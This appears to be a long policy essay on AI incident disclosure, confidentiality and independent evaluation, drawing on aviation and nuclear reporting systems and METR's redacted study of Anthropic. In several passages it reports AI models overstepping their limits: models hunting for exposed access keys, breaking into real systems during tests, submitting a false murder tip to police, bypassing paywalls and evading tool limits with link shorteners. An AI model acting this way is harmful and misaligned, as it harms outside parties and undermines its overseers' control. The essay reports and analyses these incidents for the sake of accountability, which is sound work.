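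Most incident summaries are safe to publish. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had searched public code repositories for exposed access keys. Criminals have been doing this for years, so the disclosure probably taught them little, but overseers learned that the model would do it without permission. A useful summary includes what the model did, who was harmed, how long the company took to notice and what it changed. It can leave out the exact steps and the name of any victim whose systems are still exposed. A long series of summaries might reveal which kinds of misconduct a company's monitors keep missing, so somebody should occasionally read them together, as an attacker would.

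A statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold is harder to judge. Criminals could learn from it which model to try, and spies which one to steal. However, companies already advertise what their best models can do, and a government able to steal a model has probably made the leading companies targets anyway. The fact that a model has crossed the threshold may also be the most important information the company holds for people at risk. The company can reasonably delay the statement for a few days if it needs to strengthen its security, but it should then publish it. It can withhold which harmful tasks the model completed.

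### Who should judge the hazard?

As with trade secrets, a company can claim that disclosing an embarrassing failure would be dangerous, and outsiders cannot check. Trade associations can make similar claims. Minovi complained that the EPA was rolling back its 2024 rule because of a letter from industry groups. Their security concerns may have been sincere, but their members also stood to save money from the rollback, which gave the groups a reason to exaggerate.

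Officials also have an incentive to withhold documents, because people will blame them if a document they released turns up in a terrorist's notes but will rarely hear about an accident that a withheld document could have prevented. Independent experts may have interests too, as the influenza specialists did in continuing their research.

The 1999 law sensibly required two assessments, and the government had a security agency write one and a safety agency the other. Likewise, an AI company that wants to withhold information as hazardous should have to persuade a reviewer it does not pay, and the reviewer should also hear from someone arguing for disclosure. The company should have to state what an attacker would gain beyond what is already available. If the information might be a method for causing mass deaths, a reviewer who is in doubt should withhold it, because publication is irreversible.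 Facts about the company's own conduct warrant much less caution.

The reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so each decision to withhold should expire unless the company can justify it again. The rules for the chemical scenarios had no expiry date, and they still require a resident to visit a reading room in person because of an assessment of the Internet as it was in 2000.

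## The objection that publicity discourages candour

Trade secrecy and the risk of misuse are reasons to withhold information that a company already has. The candour objection is about information that the company might never collect. If it expects to have to publish its findings, it may look less hard for dangers, write less down and record fewer near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The argument is:

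1. Companies learn about many dangers from tests they choose to run and from staff who admit mistakes.
2. Publicity makes a bad result more costly to the company, and an admission more costly to the person who makes it.
3. So companies run fewer tests, and staff report less.
4. The public loses more from this missing knowledge than it gains from reading what remains.
5. So companies should be able to keep such findings confidential.

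A company may fear losing customers or being sued if it discloses a safety problem, while an engineer may fear losing her job if she reports one. Economists have modelled the company's decision whether to disclose, and aviation regulators have about fifty years' experience with individuals deciding whether to report.

### Why a company might choose not to test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider firms that do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can announce a good result and withhold a bad one, because, as in Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or never tested. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to the firm because it must reveal whatever it learns.

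Suppose twelve firms each sell a product that causes buyers either $2 or $8 of harm per unit, with equal probability. A simple straight-line demand curve gives each firm a profit, in thousands of dollars, of (10 − *h*)², where *h* is the harm that buyers expect. Six firms can test their products for $10,000 each, and the other six would have to pay $35,000 each.

With a duty to disclose:

- A firm that does not test earns $25,000, because buyers expect the average harm of $5.
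- A firm that tests earns $64,000 if the result is good and $4,000 if it is bad, or $34,000 on average.
- The test therefore gains the firm $9,000, which is less than it costs, so no firm tests.

If firms may stay silent, the six with cheap tests run them. Three get good results, announce them and earn $64,000 each. The other three say nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish them from the six untested firms. Buyers therefore expect harm of (6 × 5 + 3 × 8) ÷ 9 = $6 from every silent firm, and each of these firms earns $16,000. A firm can expect to earn an average of $40,000 if it tests and $16,000 if it does not, a gain of $24,000 from testing.

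The duty to disclose has stopped all testing, and there is nothing left to disclose. But this does not prove that the duty is a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, because silence also misleads buyers. In this example the duty is slightly better even though nobody tests:

| Rule | Firms that test | Total benefit to buyers and firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may stay silent | 6 | $444,000 |
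| Duty to disclose | 0 | $450,000 |
| Duty to disclose, with a $2,000 penalty for not testing | 6 | $471,000 |

The totals subtract the harm and the cost of testing. They ignore the penalty itself, which only moves money from firms to the government.

The last row shows how liability for not testing changes the result. Testing was only $1,000 short of being worthwhile for the six firms with cheap tests, so a small penalty is enough to make them test, and the public gets the bad results as well as the good ones. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control which tests firms run, but they doubt that it can. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Regulators would find it even harder to list the right tests for an AI model with new abilities.

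Strict liability can also help, because it makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes, however careful the firm was. Buyers then need not worry about the risk, so in the model a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. The problem remains under a negligence rule, because firms take just enough care to avoid paying. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* likewise finds that the choice between mandatory disclosure and liability depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability cannot replace a duty to test for the worst risks.

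The model also leaves out that AI companies need to know what their systems can do in order to improve and sell them, so a duty to disclose would not stop all testing. It would be most likely to discourage tests with little commercial use, such as those of whether a system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could lead developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. California's law partly addresses this by requiring a company to run any test it promises in its safety framework, but the company can leave an awkward test out of the framework.

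Publicity can also make companies search more thoroughly for their own safety problems. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's public failure prompted Anthropic's review, though Anthropic might have done it anyway.

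### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after an identical misunderstanding. Those pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

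The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it, because they distrusted an agency that could punish the people who reported. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that the FAA then brought in the space agency NASA as an "honest broker". The new system began in 1976 and still works in much the same way, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains:

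1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, they can alert whoever is able to fix it without revealing who reported it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more details.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
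5. Reports that NASA selects for full analysis go into a public database. The pilots' association AOPA puts them at about 7% of the total.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA has found no other violation by her in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

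The original immunity protected everyone involved in a reported incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Pilots and controllers warned that without immunity people would stop reporting. Under the resulting compromise, only the person who files the report is immune.

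Reporting grew anyway, from about 400 reports a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. Online forms have made reporting easier, so the narrower immunity may still have discouraged some reports. But a system can attract thousands of reports a month without protecting everyone involved.

Airlines also collect safety data from flight recorders and from their own staff reporting schemes. A 1996 law bars the FAA from releasing safety information that an airline provides voluntarily if the agency finds that release would discourage airlines from providing it. In 2012 Congress also exempted several of these programmes' data from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Flight Safety Foundation reports that some operators have used poorly designed voluntary schemes to escape punishment despite evidence that they had not acted in the interests of safety.

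After an accident, far more becomes public. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates and publishes a report. It also opens a public docket of factual evidence, which can include interview records and maintenance data. The Board may publish a transcript of relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording. Lawyers cannot use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hold back. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open incident reporting system across Europe*.

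### What happened when Denmark published reports

The best evidence for the candour objection comes from Denmark. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

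The Danish parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred prosecutors from using reports against the people who filed them. Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

All three changes came at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to confidentiality. The cause of the earlier fall is also unclear. Before 2001 pilots could be prosecuted for what they had reported, so they may have feared press coverage less than the chance that a prosecutor would see it. Still, the number of reports halved soon after the disclosure. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) cites other research in which reporting fell sharply or stopped after contributors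 to confidential systems faced exposure, for example in court. It adds that confidential reports are typically more candid.

It is harder to show that the extra reports made flying safer. Denmark's new reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft could have strayed onto a runway, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign to prevent this. Recorded runway incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The fall may reflect the campaign's success, but recorded incursions can also fall because people report less. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistical claims that rest only on the number of reports in the American system.

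Under the new law, the Danish authority published an anonymised report every year. From 2004, the report also included analysis and described the authority's response. The Danish case is therefore a good argument for protecting the people who report, but a much weaker one for withholding what they reported.

### Nuclear peer review and public event reports

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to which every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs, according to the case summary *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*. Its reviewers assess how well plants are run and rely on candid comments from plant employees, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) describes. The Institute keeps the results confidential.

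The Institute has shared such reports with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1982, and a watchdog group tried and failed to obtain them in the *Critical Mass* case. The courts never settled whether publication would have made plant staff less candid. In 1987 the appeals court told the Commission to produce a detailed factual record of how disclosure would impair its ability to get the reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In 1991 the court again overturned a decision in the Commission's favour. In 1992 the full court adopted a rule for voluntary reports under which the Commission no longer needed to prove the effect on candour.

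The 1992 ruling gave less protection to information that companies had to submit, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) explains. The Supreme Court's 2019 *Argus Leader* decision largely removed this distinction, but the reasoning behind the distinction is still sound and fits Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which secrecy matters much less if the law can make a company collect the information and hand it over.

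A public system operates alongside this confidential one. Nuclear plants must notify the Commission of certain events, some within an hour, and must usually send a written report on the more significant ones within 60 days. The Commission normally publishes both the notifications and the reports, with the name of the plant. The events include failures that hurt nobody, such as a fault that would have stopped a safety system from working in an emergency, and many of them are near misses by the usual definition.

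Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after Three Mile Island. Peer review may have helped, but the Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can tell how much the Institute contributed. The industry's record does show that confidential reviews can continue alongside public reports of specific failures.

### Near misses in AI

The Frontier Model Forum, the main AI developers' trade body, would keep more near misses out of public view than the nuclear industry does. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that formal reports to a government should cover incidents above a clear threshold, while the voluntary exchange of safety information is generally better for near misses and other early warnings. It warns that companies would share less if sharing exposed them to penalties or lawsuits,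 or triggered a duty to file a formal report.

Some of this is sensible, since regulators could miss important results if companies had to report every odd one. The Forum also warns that a report may be premature and unreliable if its deadline assumes the company has already found the cause of the incident. This is a good reason to ask for a short first report and a fuller one later, as nuclear regulators do.

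But the Forum's own sharing scheme lacks two features that make aviation's system useful to the public. Aviation reports go to NASA, which is independent of the airlines and the regulator and publishes many of the reports it receives. The Forum's scheme began with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but there is no similar database where the public can look for them.

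Anonymity would also work differently in AI than in aviation. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from people across the aviation industry, so removing a pilot's name usually hides who she is. There are so few large AI companies that readers could often guess which one an anonymised report described, as with California's yearly summary. A reporting system could protect an AI engineer as NASA protects a pilot, but hiding her employer's identity would be harder. That may not matter much, since the case for confidentiality is strongest for individuals.

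#### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

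CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

Two days later Anthropic published a report on unintended actions during its tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

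- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told the White House and every government agency concerned. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

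This report is evidence against the strongest version of the candour objection. In it, Anthropic published embarrassing incidents that had caused little harm, and said it intended to publish such reports more often. In September it had released the transcript of a more serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions during a cybersecurity exercise, so that others could build on its analysis, much as accident investigators do when they open a docket. But a company that chooses what to publish can leave out its worst failures, so these examples do not show that every company would be equally open.

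The Philadelphia case also shows why separating near misses from harm is not enough. The tip was a false statement to the police about a real murder, and it did no harm only because the website treated it as spam. Under the Forum's approach, it might therefore belong in a voluntary exchange between companies. But the police had a reason to hear about it at once, since only they could check whether anyone had acted on it.

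A better dividing line is whether the event reached anyone outside the company. If an agent tries to submit a false tip to a copy of a police website in a sealed test, the company can learn from the mistake in private for a while. If the tip reaches the real website, the police need to know. The company can tell them without telling the public on the same day, so fear of publicity does not justify a delay.

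### Which records should stay confidential, and for how long?

The case for confidentiality is strongest for records that depend most on a person's willingness to speak. An engineer who writes "I switched off the monitor by mistake" gives her company information that a regulator could not easily order her to produce, and the public has little need to know her name. Records of when an incident happened, or how long the company took to notice it, depend much less on candour.

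| Record | What should stay confidential | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's account of her own mistake | Her name and her exact words | Permanently, unless she committed a crime or hid the problem deliberately |
| Peer review of a company's safety practices | Staff comments and reviewers' opinions | Permanently, but any specific failure they uncover follows the rules below |
| A near miss contained inside the company | The company's name and the details | Until a summary within about three months; the company's name within a year |
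| An event that reached outsiders but hurt nobody | Names of staff, and of victims who want privacy or are still vulnerable | Victims hear immediately; the public gets a short account within days |
| An event that caused serious harm | Names of junior staff and details that would help an attacker | First facts within days; a full report and docket when the investigation ends |
| Results of a test that the law requires | Nothing on grounds of candour | No delay |

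The periods are matters of judgement. Three months gives a company time to investigate a contained near miss and repair its cause. Waiting a year to name the company would encourage companies to report such events, and would do outsiders little harm if the fault affected only an internal test. If customers are already using a model with the same fault, the company should tell them sooner.

The last row follows from Polinsky and Shavell's model. When the law requires a test, a company cannot avoid a bad result by skipping it, so keeping the result secret does not lead to more testing. The company might still run the test carelessly, which is a reason for an inspector to check the method. It could also have a separate reason to withhold part of the result, for example if that part describes a method that would help an attacker.

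Protection from punishment should also be limited, as it is for pilots. An engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake should not lose her job over it. Her employer should not escape responsibility for harm to outsiders by filing a report, and it should lose any leniency if it reports late. Aviation's ten-day limit can run from the day a person learns of a violation or should have learned of it. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's treatment in the Philadelphia case would depend on when it noticed the tip or should have noticed it, so a company's incident report should give the dates of both the event and its discovery.

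## Outside evaluators and the power to redact

Protecting trade secrets, preventing misuse and preserving candour are stronger reasons for a company to keep its records from the public than from one trustworthy outsider. Some companies have therefore tried a compromise in which an independent evaluator reads their files and publishes its conclusions. This resembles a financial audit, in which all investors can read the auditor's opinion although hardly any of them see the company's ledgers.

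How much the public gains from an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluator may publish and who decides that. At the leading AI companies, evaluators have usually reached their own conclusions, while the company has decided which non-public facts they could publish.

### METR's terms

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives its terms at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information.

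METR used similar terms for its May 2026 report on four companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence METR could use in its public report. The companies had "no editorial control", so they could keep facts out of the public report but could not change METR's conclusions.

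METR's right to mention redactions is valuable because it stops a company from passing off a hidden result as no result, which firms can do in Dye's model. Readers of a METR report know when evidence is missing and whether it mattered, but not what it was, so they have to trust that METR weighed it sensibly.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

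The companies were especially worried that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could take secrets to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder to produce comparisons of companies like the one METR made in May.

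A separate source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The two sides then argue about redactions.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

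Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, and that, according to the contract, some laboratories already use it. If so, companies will sometimes share confidential information without keeping a veto over its publication.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic explained its own policy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

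Under this policy, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company with that power can keep a promise of editorial independence and still remove most of the evidence, which is roughly what happened three weeks later.

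### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen people or groups of staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". That access included measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

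Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

#### How fast, and why

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

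Readers can see part of the evidence for this. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

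METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was substantially uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

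The 80% figure matters a great deal for policy. Suppose progress has sped up from 1 to 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed without AI would be about 1.2. If AI is responsible for only 30%, it would be about 1.7. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. That limit could slow Anthropic a lot if AI's share is 80%, but not much if it is 30%.

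#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

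Anthropic told METR that it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic seems to have redacted more than its training methods, since estimates and forecasts are measurements. Still, a detailed breakdown of progress could show a rival which kinds of research were working.

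Anthropic also limited the study by dropping, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Outsiders know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. The public has an interest in how Anthropic divides its computing power because Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

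### What readers can infer from a verdict

An expert's conclusion is evidence even if she can't show her reasons. The evidence is weaker the more often she would reach the same conclusion if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company's progress has doubled, and an evaluator who has read the company's files says it has. If she would say this in 80% of cases where it was true and 20% of cases where it was false, you should now be 80% confident. If she tends to be too easily impressed and would say it in 50% of cases where it was false, you should be only about 62% confident. You can check for this tendency if she publishes her evidence. If she doesn't, you have to rely on her reputation, and METR has had few chances to build one on this question because hardly anyone else has measured progress from inside a company.

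If a company lets an evaluator publish a result that embarrasses it, readers can worry less about bias in the company's favour. But Anthropic's interests were mixed, so readers can't easily tell which way it wanted METR to lean, or correct METR's estimate for any influence it might have had. Fast progress could alarm regulators. It could also appeal to investors, and Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress would also support Amodei's argument for a slowdown.

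Readers can partly check METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's progress is, since the published benchmark figure of 1.9 is close to the overall conclusion. METR's estimate of AI's share is much harder to check because, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, so her post shows roughly how much a well-informed reader can check without it.

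Cotra accepted METR's conclusions and tried to work out their implications. She reasoned that researchers' labour is only one input to progress, so AI must speed up researchers much more than it speeds up results. She estimated, though she was very uncertain, that AI now makes researchers about ten times faster. She noted that this fitted surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the figure at about twelve. But those reports came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. When a company redacts the best evidence, readers may give too much weight to the weaker evidence that remains.

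METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish, but METR did not go that far. The redacted evidence might have raised METR's estimate or just not lowered it.

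### Anthropic's August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gives outsiders a rare chance to see both what a company told them and what it wrote for itself.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 by one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

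A difference of 0.03 would normally be trivial, but Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- It observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

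In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public had heard four rather different things within about three months, if we include the passage that it saw only because of METR:

| Source | What it said about the acceleration |
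|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Just below 2, but "plausible we do exceed" it |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review, 5 November | The July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

Anthropic's public sentence in August was literally true, since its best estimate was below two. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the figure was safely below two, when the company privately thought it might be above. The missing caveat seems unlikely to have helped a rival, who would have learned only that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was slightly above or below two. Anthropic also had the right to keep the caveat out of METR's review in November but did not. It may have had less reason to protect the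 caveat by then, but it could probably have published it in August.

METR caught this only because Anthropic let it read the private report, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators deep access. But readers waited almost three months for the correction, and they would not have needed an evaluator if Anthropic had published one more sentence.

### The request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. White refused for Anthropic on 4 December. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which might help other developers. She called the redactions a "trade-off" that Anthropic was still assessing.

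Byrne wrote back to White the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI developers. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with one another ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, Anthropic had six days left to answer.

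Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White refused on the grounds that other AI developers might benefit, but they would learn nothing from a document that only the committee read. Anthropic had already shown the same material to METR, so it evidently thought at least one outsider could be trusted with it.

But Anthropic has a reason to treat a parliamentary committee differently. METR agreed to let Anthropic decide which non-public facts to publish, while a committee might decide for itself. In December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a court in California had sealed. Anthropic could ask Byrne for a written promise of confidentiality, or let members read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy. If it refused even that, it would have to have some objection besides the risk of rivals seeing the report.

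The committee's members or their advisers could tell the public whether they thought METR's conclusions were fair, without publishing any redacted figures. The members would be answerable to voters, and Anthropic has no say over who sits on the committee. A second opinion would also benefit the many people at risk in countries whose parliaments have even less influence over Anthropic than Britain's does.

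The United States Congress can go further by compelling companies to hand over documents. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions in the public report, but was willing to accept the redactions if METR could not otherwise have published it.

### Is METR independent enough?

Readers who have to take an evaluator's word for something need to know whether the evaluator is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

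The first complaint starts from METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that the rules for accountants would require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The November study raised a similar problem, because one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work and had declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

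METR says it relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It does use a large amount of free computing from those companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, by contrast, pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator.

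Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It faulted Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model, partly because the sample was too small, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. In November METR contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. An evaluator that was simply protecting Anthropic would probably not have published either finding.

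These findings don't show that METR is free from pressure. It acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It might therefore criticise a company's reasoning more freely than its redactions. Outsiders would find that bias very hard to detect, because they can't see the redacted passages.

Gyges's complaint about staff is also reasonable. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders and has worked with at least five large AI companies. A small team can answer one well-chosen question in eleven weeks, as METR did, but it can't watch everything a company does with its models. METR's size also worries companies. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and later tried to reach internal data through a page METR had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes they got no sensitive information and has since spent more on security.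 Still, a company could reasonably fear that an evaluator with deep access would become a target for the company's rivals and foreign spies.

The most serious complaint is that outside evaluators lack authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the law puts those supervisors there, so a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their report. Anthropic invited METR, chose what to show it, dropped one of its questions and redacted its evidence. METR could not have overruled any of these decisions and could only tell the public about them, which it did.

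### The case for auditing in confidence

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and his colleagues defend confidential access in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026. They call for independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. They argue that public transparency isn't enough on its own, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise.

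The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. They range from examining a system for a limited time to checking it continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. METR's study of Anthropic seems closer to the bottom, because it lasted eleven weeks and depended on records that the company had agreed to provide.

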